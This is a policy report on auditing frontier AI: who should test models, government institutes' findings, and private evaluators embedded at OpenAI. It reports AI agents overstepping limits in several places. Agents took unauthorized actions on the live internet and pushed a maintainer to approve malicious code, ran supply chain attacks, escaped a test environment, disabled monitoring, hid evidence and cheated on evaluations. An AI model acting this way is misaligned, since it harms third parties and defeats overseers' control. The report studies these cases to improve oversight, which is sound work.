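For AI, they recommend that public bodies participate directly in gray-box and white-box tests for critical risks, such as help with cyberattacks or weapons. These tests need deep access to the model, and criminals could learn from the results how to misuse it. There are few leading developers, so even a slow public body might be able to keep up.

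Private auditors under public oversight could check governance and most security claims, because other industries have established methods for this work. They could also run standardized black-box tests. The government would accredit these auditors and penalize bad work. A public body would still need to do some security audits, because they could reveal information that would harm the public if it leaked.

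The recommendation depends heavily on how dangerous AI is. Stein and colleagues give advanced AI an average score between 1.7 and 2.86, from just above credit ratings to above nuclear cybersecurity. Someone who thinks the risks are low could follow the same three steps and give most of the auditing work to private firms.

These case studies suggest that a team for critical tests might include government officials, outside experts and senior staff from the developer. The developer's staff could explain how the model works, but after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, it would be unwise to let them judge the evidence.

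### How many public auditors

Stein and colleagues estimate that a government in a large jurisdiction such as the United States would need hundreds of full-time auditors if AI is as critical as nuclear energy or aviation. They counted the regulators' audit staff in other industries, divided by the industry's revenue and multiplied by $25 billion, their figure for American generative AI in 2024:

| Regime | Audit staff per $1 billion of revenue | Equivalent for AI |
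|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 67 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aircraft certification | 29 | 600–900 |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | 14 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 7 | 100–200 |
| Credit ratings, company accounts, radio devices | Under 1 | Under 30 |

The researchers call this a first, simplistic estimate. They calculated the nuclear figure by dividing 36 staff by a market size they had to guess. Under their method, a developer with twice the revenue would also need twice as many auditors, even if it released the same number of models.

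They also asked 11 people with experience of AI auditing how much work it takes to check one model. The answers varied widely, but they provide a second way to estimate the total. If risks are high, four kinds of intensive test could each need 10 to 100 people for a month: expert attempts to misuse the model, searches for hidden abilities, studies of how people use it, and studies of its effects on society. The four tests would take 40 to 400 person-months per model. If six developers each released two models a year, the tests would require 40 to 400 people working full-time.

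The skills of audit staff matter as much as their number. In aviation and medical devices, where regulators judge the products themselves, Stein and colleagues estimate that 70 to 90 percent of audit staff are technical specialists. The SEC's experience with Madoff also suggests that skill matters, because its teams had the authority to demand evidence but didn't know which evidence they needed.

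Stein and colleagues measure how well the type of auditor fits the conditions in each of nine industry regimes, but not whether any of the regimes works. They assume that a better fit leads to better audits, and aviation shows the weakness of that assumption. It ranks second for public involvement because the FAA takes part in all three steps, yet Boeing's employees did much of the checking of the 737 MAX. An agency can have the final say and still depend on the company for nearly all its information.

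### The case for mostly private auditors

Brundage and colleagues would rely mainly on private auditors, under rules that the government approves and helps enforce. One reason is that few organizations have all the skills an AI audit needs, but private auditors could form consortia or hire subcontractors to supply the missing ones.

Speed is another reason. Brundage and colleagues want continuous monitoring of things that change quickly, such as a model's answers to users, and new reviews after major releases or serious accidents. They doubt that governments alone could keep up. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that public bodies' resources are inflexible, but they think independence matters more when a mistake could harm many people.

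There is also a political argument for keeping some auditors outside government. If a single agency had sole power to inspect every leading model and block its release, politicians could use it to punish a developer they disliked or protect one they favored. Brundage and colleagues want auditors free from political as well as commercial influence. A private system doesn't guarantee this, because a government that accredits auditors can also threaten to revoke their accreditation. The recent replacement of nearly the entire PCAOB board shows how quickly control of such a body can change.

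Private auditors would also need safeguards to keep them independent of the companies they audit. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, and that people wait before leaving an auditor to work for a developer, or the reverse. The government could require audits of companies that sell it AI, with stricter audits for health and defense. To protect trade secrets, a few auditors might read the most sensitive material only at the developer's offices. Auditors might also use AI to summarize material too sensitive to share.

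Their four AI Assurance Levels would tell readers how much to trust the result:

| Level | What the auditor does | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and mainly judges a particular system | Best current practice; recommended as a minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Gets more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
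| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions on trust and examines more of the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The levels describe how an audit is done, regardless of who does it. The SEC's examinations of Madoff would rank near the bottom, even though a government agency conducted them, because the examiners accepted his records and explanations. A label such as AAL-1 might have warned investors who understood it not to rely on those examinations.

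### What would settle the disagreement

Both papers recommend outside auditors with access to non-public information, public oversight of private auditors, and protection against conflicts of interest. Both would let private auditors check governance and most security claims. They differ mainly on who should test a model's most dangerous abilities. Stein and colleagues would assign those tests to public bodies or to auditors that public bodies appoint.

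The two papers disagree less about that last option than the labels "public" and "private" suggest. Both could accept a government assigning METR to test a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The remaining questions are whether government staff are skilled enough to do critical tests, and whether private auditors report honestly when the developer chooses them.

An experiment could address both. Researchers could plant flaws in copies of a model and give the same copies, access and deadline to three teams: government staff, private auditors appointed by a public body, and private auditors chosen and paid by the developer under the safeguards that Brundage and colleagues propose. The researchers would then check each team's working files to see which flaws it found, and its report to see which it included.

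If government staff found far fewer flaws than either private team, that would support Brundage and colleagues' doubts about public expertise. If the developer's team found as many flaws as the appointed team but reported fewer, that would support Stein and colleagues' insistence on independence for critical audits. If all three did equally well, governments could choose among them based on cost, speed and the risk of leaks.

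Researchers would need to test each team on about 80 flaws to distinguish reliably between a team that finds 60 percent of them and one that finds 80 percent. They would also have to repeat the experiment over several years, because an auditor that is honest on its first contract may become more lenient as it comes to depend on the client.

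## What government institutes have found when testing frontier AI

Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies test the most dangerous abilities of AI models. Two government institutes, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), already do this. Neither can force a developer to hand over a model or stop it from releasing one.

### Two institutes with very different budgets

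The British government set up AISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It belonged to the science department, DSIT, until the government split DSIT's work among three other departments in 2026. AISI does research and, unlike a regulator, doesn't approve or ban models, as Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* notes. AISI says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. In October 2026, the government promised it another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

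CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. Like AISI, it began in 2023 as an AI Safety Institute. As of May 2026, Congress had not made it permanent by law, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI's 2026 funding is about $10 million, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report in The Indian Express. AISI gets about $88 million a year at the exchange rate in that report, almost nine times as much.

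Stein and colleagues' survey suggested that intensive tests of six developers' models would take 40 to 400 people, and AISI's technical staff falls within that range. At $250,000 a year per tester, CAISI's whole budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computers.

### How the institutes get models

Both institutes depend on voluntary agreements. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already renegotiated its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that developers often supply versions of their models with fewer or no safeguards. Experts from other parts of the government can join the tests, and some tests can take place in classified facilities.

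An executive order in June 2026 added a formal process for testing models' hacking abilities, but participation remained voluntary. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), government agencies develop a classified test, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be covered. The government then asks the developer for up to 30 days' access to a covered model before the developer releases it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

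The White House said on August 3 that it had finalized its voluntary AI testing framework, but it didn't disclose the document, the measures it would use or when testing would begin (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The document was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It makes sense to keep hacking tests secret, since a developer could train a model to do well or badly on them. But the Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes using federally funded research centers as assessors because they don't take money from AI developers.

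Britain has a larger institute than the United States, but the leading developers are American. In September 2026, news outlets reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. AISI said in a letter that Anthropic had given no organization outside the United States access to Mythos 5.1. The following month, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But he said Britain had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

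### Flaws in ChatGPT Agent

AI agents are systems that use a model to carry out long tasks with little supervision. In July 2025, CAISI looked for security flaws in one of them, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites on a customer's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), early access helped CAISI understand the agent's design before it attacked the version that customers used.

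CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's agent. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. The attack CAISI developed worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker and learned otherwise only through further analysis, which a team with less time might not have done.

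The work required expertise in both cybersecurity and AI agents, but OpenAI's account doesn't suggest that it required government powers or secret information. A good private security firm could probably have done it.

AISI had deeper access for a project on biological misuse that began in May 2025. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of models with some guardrails removed, and internal policy guidance. OpenAI also turned off the system that would have banned AISI's accounts. The teams met about once a week until the release of GPT-5 in August, and AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI changed its software, its enforcement of policies and the training of its filters. According to OpenAI, AISI thought the safeguards became substantially stronger.

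These projects fixed real problems, but the account comes from the company whose products improved. The work also had a purpose besides informing governments. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says that the institute aims to help developers strengthen their systems. An institute that helps improve a safeguard may later judge it too kindly, much as an accountant who advises a client may hesitate to criticize the result, although AISI does not risk losing a consulting fee.

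### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but didn't release it to the public, because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing. It published its findings six days after the announcement.

AISI found that the model continued to improve at short hacking exercises and improved significantly at simulated multi-step attacks. Soon afterwards, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of these simulated attacks.

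AISI's confirmation was useful because a developer that calls its model too dangerous to release is also advertising how powerful it is, whereas AISI had nothing to sell. But Anthropic had already restricted the model by the time AISI published, and a test of ability doesn't usually identify a particular fault for the developer to fix.

AISI argued in 2024 that state-backed evaluators can use national security information that others lack. It also works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organizations on protecting their networks, so its results can quickly inform public advice. But any skilled evaluator with the same access could have measured how well Mythos Preview did on these exercises.

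### When AISI's tests reached real people

In July 2026, AISI lost control of some of the agents it was testing. It had run a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models to compare two simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that in 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organizations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorized actions | Actions |
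|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It used accounts of people it had invented to press one of the project's maintainers to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

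The agents didn't break out of a closed test environment. AISI had deliberately given them internet access, because a human attacker would have it, and had turned off the developers' filters against hacking. It made several mistakes in designing the test:

- In some runs, errors in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond the intended limits. But agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.
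- AISI didn't specifically tell the agents not to use the internet to deceive people.
- Nobody was monitoring the runs as they happened. The actions began on July 25, and AISI noticed them on July 28, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. It then stopped the tests within an hour.

AISI acknowledged that it had not reconsidered the risk of internet access quickly enough as models improved. On July 21, a week before it discovered the incident, it had reported finding that models cheated in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

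Private tests have gone wrong too. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its own hacking tests and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorized access to organizations' systems from a third party's test environment. Public ownership didn't prevent basic errors in test design, but this comparison doesn't show that AISI was less careful, because AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose.

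AISI published its account in early August, including its own mistakes. This suggests it is willing to report problems, although GitHub, which hosted the software project, and some of the people the agents contacted would probably have found out anyway. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and resumed most of its work around the end of September, with tighter control of internet access and live monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It also planned to have METR, a nonprofit, review the incident.

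### GPT-6 Astra

The incident helped AISI decide what to look for next. When OpenAI gave it GPT-6 Astra before release, AISI built simulations to see whether the model would attack software outside the limits of a security test. AISI again turned off the filters, but this time the agents could not reach any real systems.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2 percent of AISI's test runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent, and GPT-5.5 never did. GPT-6 Astra still did it occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits clearer. Unlike the older models, it often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgment, which it sometimes treated as approval.

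The main weakness of the test is that the model may have recognized the simulation and behaved differently as a result. AISI thought the model might try the same thing outside a simulation. It also warned that tests based on past incidents can't reveal new kinds of failure.

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reached a more favorable conclusion, that the model is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both results could be true, since a model can behave better on average and worse in one situation. But someone who read only OpenAI's summary would not have known about that situation. AISI published its result on September 28, more than three weeks after OpenAI published the model's system card, its main safety report. Help Net Security does not mention OpenAI making any changes in response, although AISI noted that OpenAI's standard safeguards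 are designed to block this behavior.

As with Mythos Preview, the published test required nothing that only a government could supply. AISI's position inside government seems to have mattered more in a test it reported in December. It had spent five months building a simulated company network, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. The NCSC helped review the network's security, then used the results to advise British organizations to revisit their risk assessments, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

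AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into the network. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts that ran to the end. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

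But AISI had made another configuration error, which gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. The NCSC's review either missed the error or didn't cover that part of the network. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI will correct the starting position in future versions, and that internet access was off in every run. The network also had no security team to respond to an attack, so the result doesn't show that the models could break into a well-defended company.

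### California's lawsuit

A government can also use its legal powers to find out what a developer has done. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents running on OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. The suit alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and created a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

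Bonta's office also alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It said it had published detailed reports, notified the affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards.

The state seems to have learned much of this from OpenAI itself. Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena later that month. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the complaint says that OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Bonta's office says that OpenAI itself admitted to the figure of 80 but hasn't answered the office's detailed questions about those incidents. Without the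 answers, outsiders can't tell how many of the 80 were serious.

Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the complaint also cites OpenAI's published research, including its disclosure in October that agents inside the company were able to disable monitoring. Developers may publish less if they expect their own reports to become evidence against them, though they already have reasons to stay quiet. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* notes that AI companies often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

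If California's account is right, about seven weeks of legal pressure produced much less than AISI obtained by agreement in 2025. But AISI was helping OpenAI improve a product, while California was looking for evidence of wrongdoing, which gives a developer far more reason to resist. Voluntary access therefore probably works worst when the information would do the company the most harm. The lawsuit may eventually produce more, because a court can order a company to hand over documents and its employees to testify under oath.

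AISI's technical experts must rely on the developer's consent. California has legal power but no equivalent staff, and the SEC's failure to expose Madoff showed how little such power can achieve without expertise. Some governments are trying to combine legal power with technical expertise. The EU's AI Act lets regulators demand information from developers, and some members of Congress want to require independent security audits.

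### How much the institutes test

Nobody outside the institutes can calculate what share of major models they have tested. CAISI said in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. It didn't name the models in that announcement, and several evaluations may have covered the same one.

AISI publishes more, but its publications are also incomplete. Between January and October 2026, it published separate posts on its tests of Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra and the Chinese model Kimi K3, which it tested with CAISI. It also published an analysis of why Mythos 5 misbehaved in the July incident. None of these posts was about a Google model, although AISI has tested Gemini. The clearest known gap in its coverage, at least as of September, is Mythos 5.1.

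The length of the work varies widely. AISI's staff needed about six hours to get past the safeguards on a new version of ChatGPT in 2026, while the biological misuse project lasted about three months. Short tests can make a model look weaker than it is. AISI found that agents can solve harder tasks when evaluators let them use more computing power.

Most of this testing measures what models can do and how well their safeguards work. It offers little evidence about whether a developer protects its model weights or follows its release policy. In one exception, AISI attacked the systems that frontier AI companies use to monitor models internally, which is closer to an audit of the companies' controls.

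AISI's staff have found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested, according to the New York Times report. This suggests they are good at finding problems, but it doesn't measure audit quality. Nobody has published a backcheck showing how many problems AISI missed or left out of its reports.

### Independence from developers and politicians

Neither institute depends on fees from the companies it tests, but both need access to those companies' models. A developer could punish a critical report by refusing access to its next model, much as a company can dismiss an auditor. Some evidence suggests that OpenAI hasn't done this. Two months after its unfavorable report on GPT-6 Astra, AISI published results on GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had let it test without the usual protections against hacking. This one example can't show whether AISI ever softens a report to keep its access.

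OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in credits for using their models to support British government work on biological threats, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. The credits don't go to AISI, but they may make ministers less willing to support it in a dispute with either company.

Politicians have changed what both institutes do. The British institute's founding document covered both safety and security. In February 2025, the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name. It said in DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The minister responsible said that the institute's work would not change, and it has continued to study and publish on deception and loss of control.

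The Trump administration renamed the American institute CAISI a few months later, and the institute's renegotiated agreements reflect the commerce secretary's instructions. The administration intervened more directly in 2026, when it pushed out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, according to Tom's Hardware. Burns had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, and White House officials were reportedly concerned about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. He had given up his Anthropic shares to take the job.

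Experience at a leading developer gives a tester valuable skills but can also make the tester seem biased. AISI takes this risk with its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, who used to lead the governance team at OpenAI. Leung also advises the prime minister on AI, which gives AISI direct access to the head of government but puts one of its leaders close to politicians who might want good news about a developer.

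## What private evaluators have been able to check inside AI companies

Government institutes have mostly tested models, so they have learned little about how companies train them or monitor their use. In 2026, private evaluators began to work inside the companies. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that their developers can't fully trust, sent researchers to OpenAI. In November, OpenAI announced longer agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

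Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this kind of access. Outside evaluators have often received only the finished model, shortly before release, but a dangerous model could do harm while only the company's staff are using it. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place the model runs. And a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Apollo argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants to do more embedded work, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

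### Who funds the evaluators

Donations fund METR, and AI companies give it free access to models and tokens, the units of text that developers normally charge for. METR says on its donation page that it can't accept money from employees of frontier AI companies, or money that those employees direct. Elizabeth Barnes, its founder, writes that METR has not taken payment from these companies for running evaluations. But it competes with them on pay, because it has to hire people who could work for them instead.

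Some other evaluators may be paid. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company offers all outside assessors payment or free use of its models, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the result. The hope of another contract could still influence an evaluator.

Press accounts disagree about Apollo's legal form. ITPro calls all four of OpenAI's assessors firms, while CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) includes Apollo in a group of evaluators that are mostly nonprofits. Apollo also offers its own product, Watcher.

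| Evaluator | Legal form and funding | Payment from developers | Access | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit; donations | None for evaluations, but free access and tokens | OpenAI's internal code, documents and some staff | Publishes reports after companies' redactions |
| Redwood Research | Nonprofit; donations | Unclear | Same OpenAI pilot as METR | Published a joint summary with METR |
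| Apollo Research | Legal form unclear | Unclear | OpenAI's training data, rewards and saved models, under the November agreement | Two reports, after redactions |
| Transluce | Nonprofit; donations | None for its OpenAI pilot, but free computing | OpenAI's internal tests and some unreleased models | Own report, but nothing about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | For-profit; investors and customers | Unclear | Internal workings of OpenAI's models during training | Some findings |
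| Irregular | For-profit; investors and customers | Unclear | Models for hacking tests before release | OpenAI reviewed its GPT-5 report before publication |

Even evaluators that live on donations depend on the companies for access to their next models, as the government institutes do.

### Tests before release

Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 show that earlier evaluators could use their work for research but needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing it. OpenAI also treated the outputs of unreleased models, and anything an evaluator discovered by using them, as confidential. So an evaluator that found a danger in a model OpenAI used internally but never released would have needed OpenAI's permission to warn the public.

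Some evaluators received more than the finished model. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that assessors of its o3 model had tested early versions as well as the final release candidates. It named METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs (now Irregular) among the organizations it worked with.

Outsiders have also reviewed OpenAI's methods without repeating its tests. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI retrained copies of it to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few organizations outside the leading developers could have run that experiment, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to examine its methods and results. OpenAI changed the experiment in response to some of their recommendations and explained why it rejected others. This review was closer to an audit than most model testing is, but the assessors relied on evidence OpenAI produced.

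METR (2026), in its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol, says OpenAI monitored the model's use inside the company and shared incidents with METR. In some, the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehavior. METR also saw the model reason about the test it was taking. METR says it might worry more if a later model misbehaved much less often, because that model could have learned to evade detection. Tests before release can't show whether training fixed the behavior or only hid it, and an evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems to find out.

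### A month with four companies

METR took a broader approach for its *Frontier Risk Report*. From February 16 to March 16, 2026, it assessed the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For this assessment, a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, he had to imagine he was a malicious version of Claude and work out how to start running an AI system without permission and without getting caught.

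This exercise tested the company's defenses as well as the model. It relied on a person's imagination, so it could miss methods that only an AI would think of. It could also overstate the danger if the tester was better at planning than the model.

METR told readers that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted it. Readers therefore knew whether METR thought the redacted material mattered, even though they couldn't see it.

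### Testing OpenAI's monitoring system

METR and Redwood had closer access to OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot from July 21 to August 11. CNA reported that each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers had to use OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. AI companies worry that evaluators could take valuable information to competitors.

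The researchers tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide many of their actions from the monitors. They also found a possible way for agents to get around security restrictions.

Two people with inside access found these weaknesses in three weeks. Customers couldn't have found them by testing the finished product, so the access clearly helped. But nobody has published a backcheck showing what the two missed. OpenAI was also expanding the monitoring system during the pilot, and the researchers assessed it only as it stood on or before July 21.

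The public learned much less than OpenAI did. METR and Redwood gave the company a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, and OpenAI could redact sensitive information from it. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, they couldn't reveal on their own what OpenAI had redacted. They said they expected more transparency in the future.

OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards it was using. The evaluators had not checked the fixes, so the public has only OpenAI's statement to rely on. A short return visit could establish whether the known weaknesses were fixed. OpenAI and METR have since agreed in principle on another, broader assessment of the monitoring system.

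### The Hugging Face inquiry

METR and Redwood also investigated the July attack on Hugging Face. METR reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack and that the agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test scored them.

Two people from METR and one from another nonprofit did the work. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for six days in total. If each message or file took a minute to read, the three could have read about 8,600 of the 70,000 in that time, working eight hours a day.

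The investigators therefore left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had significantly worse judgment than human researchers. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' conclusions often left out important details, were wrong or sounded too confident. He also said the team lacked good methods for understanding what many agents were trying to do together.

The time limit made some errors more likely, and more staff or more days would have reduced that risk. Greenblatt's second problem is harder to solve, because no type of auditor yet has a reliable method for investigating large groups of agents. The investigators were open about these weaknesses, which makes their findings easier to judge and suggests that they were willing to publish information that made their own work look less thorough.

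### OpenAI's November agreements

OpenAI's agreements of November 16 give the four assessors different jobs. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out procedures for dispute resolution, conflict-of-interest disclosure and cooling-off periods.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Check whether models try to undermine human control | Look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest training run that uses rewards | Assess OpenAI's own tests of model behavior | Monitor training and help fix problems |
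| Time | Four months | Unclear | Six weeks from early December | Unclear |
| Contact with staff | Employees OpenAI selects | Unclear | Researchers OpenAI approves | Works with OpenAI's researchers |
| Publication | Two reports, after redactions | Unclear | One report, after redactions | Some findings |
| Payment | Unclear | Unclear, but METR normally takes none | None | Unclear |

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI allows the most detailed published check of training. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo can examine relevant code, training data, rewards and the model's reasoning, and question versions of the model from different points in training. It could therefore see whether a reward made deception more common. But it can examine only the claims, models and periods agreed on.

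Apollo's six people would provide 24 person-months of work if they all worked full-time. That is within the 10 to 100 person-months that Stein and colleagues' experts estimated for one intensive test of a model, but Apollo will examine more than one.

Apollo, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, says it can't publish what employees tell it in interviews unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo could look for logs that prove it, or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If Apollo found no such logs and OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions, but couldn't repeat what the engineer said.

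OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but it may not ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it makes the company look bad. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions, though readers still can't judge the redacted evidence for themselves.

Transluce's terms are the clearest. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the nonprofit will review some of OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task properly. Transluce can also read transcripts and documents that OpenAI uses to argue that a model is safe. It may ask for more access and will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

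Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If a test failed on one of those models, Transluce would have to show the same failure on a released model before telling the public. Its complete report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can also hear complaints about access and redactions. It oversees the company, but its members may not want to publish findings that embarrass OpenAI.

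OpenAI selected the training run, but METR can set its own priorities within it. METR can sample versions of the model, read transcripts and examine records from the monitoring system. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the work was narrower than the survey of misbehavior METR had proposed in October. Even if METR examines this run well, it might learn nothing about other runs.

### Employee-like access

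In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its access isn't comparable to that. METR had argued in October that evaluators should ideally be able to use the same code and computer systems as an employee studying similar questions.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*) that only two assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thinks talking to employees matters because they can tell evaluators what the evaluators have overlooked. Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on the approved list.

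OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and seek official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with assessors, said OpenAI was giving them deep access to sensitive tools and models that mattered for checking its safety claims.

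Starting with a narrow task seems reasonable, because six weeks is too short to examine a whole company and evaluators can prove or disprove a specific claim. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends organizing the work around such claims. But this works only if somebody also checks the claims a company would prefer not to discuss. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

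OpenAI's program therefore falls short of Altman's promise, though it gives evaluators evidence that outsiders rarely see. If the next agreements are broader, the November ones may prove to be a sensible first step. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment in early 2027, with access to more models and to information about how test results affect release decisions.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

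In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. A spokesperson told CNBC that the three had violated company policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it remained committed to embedded assessments.

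Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. After the November announcement, he called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Balesni said that in his last week at OpenAI he watched evaluators negotiate for small improvements in access, although Altman had already promised far more.

Outsiders can't tell from these accounts why OpenAI dismissed the three. A company may have good reason to punish an employee who improperly shares trade secrets, and the former employees may be bitter about losing their jobs. But they saw the negotiations from inside, and Transluce's description of its own terms supports their complaint about access.

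The dismissals could affect evaluations even if OpenAI had a valid reason for them. Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. An evaluator who is allowed to interview an employee might then still learn nothing. A clear rule on what employees may tell evaluators, with protection for those who follow it, would reduce this risk.

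### Programs at Anthropic and Google

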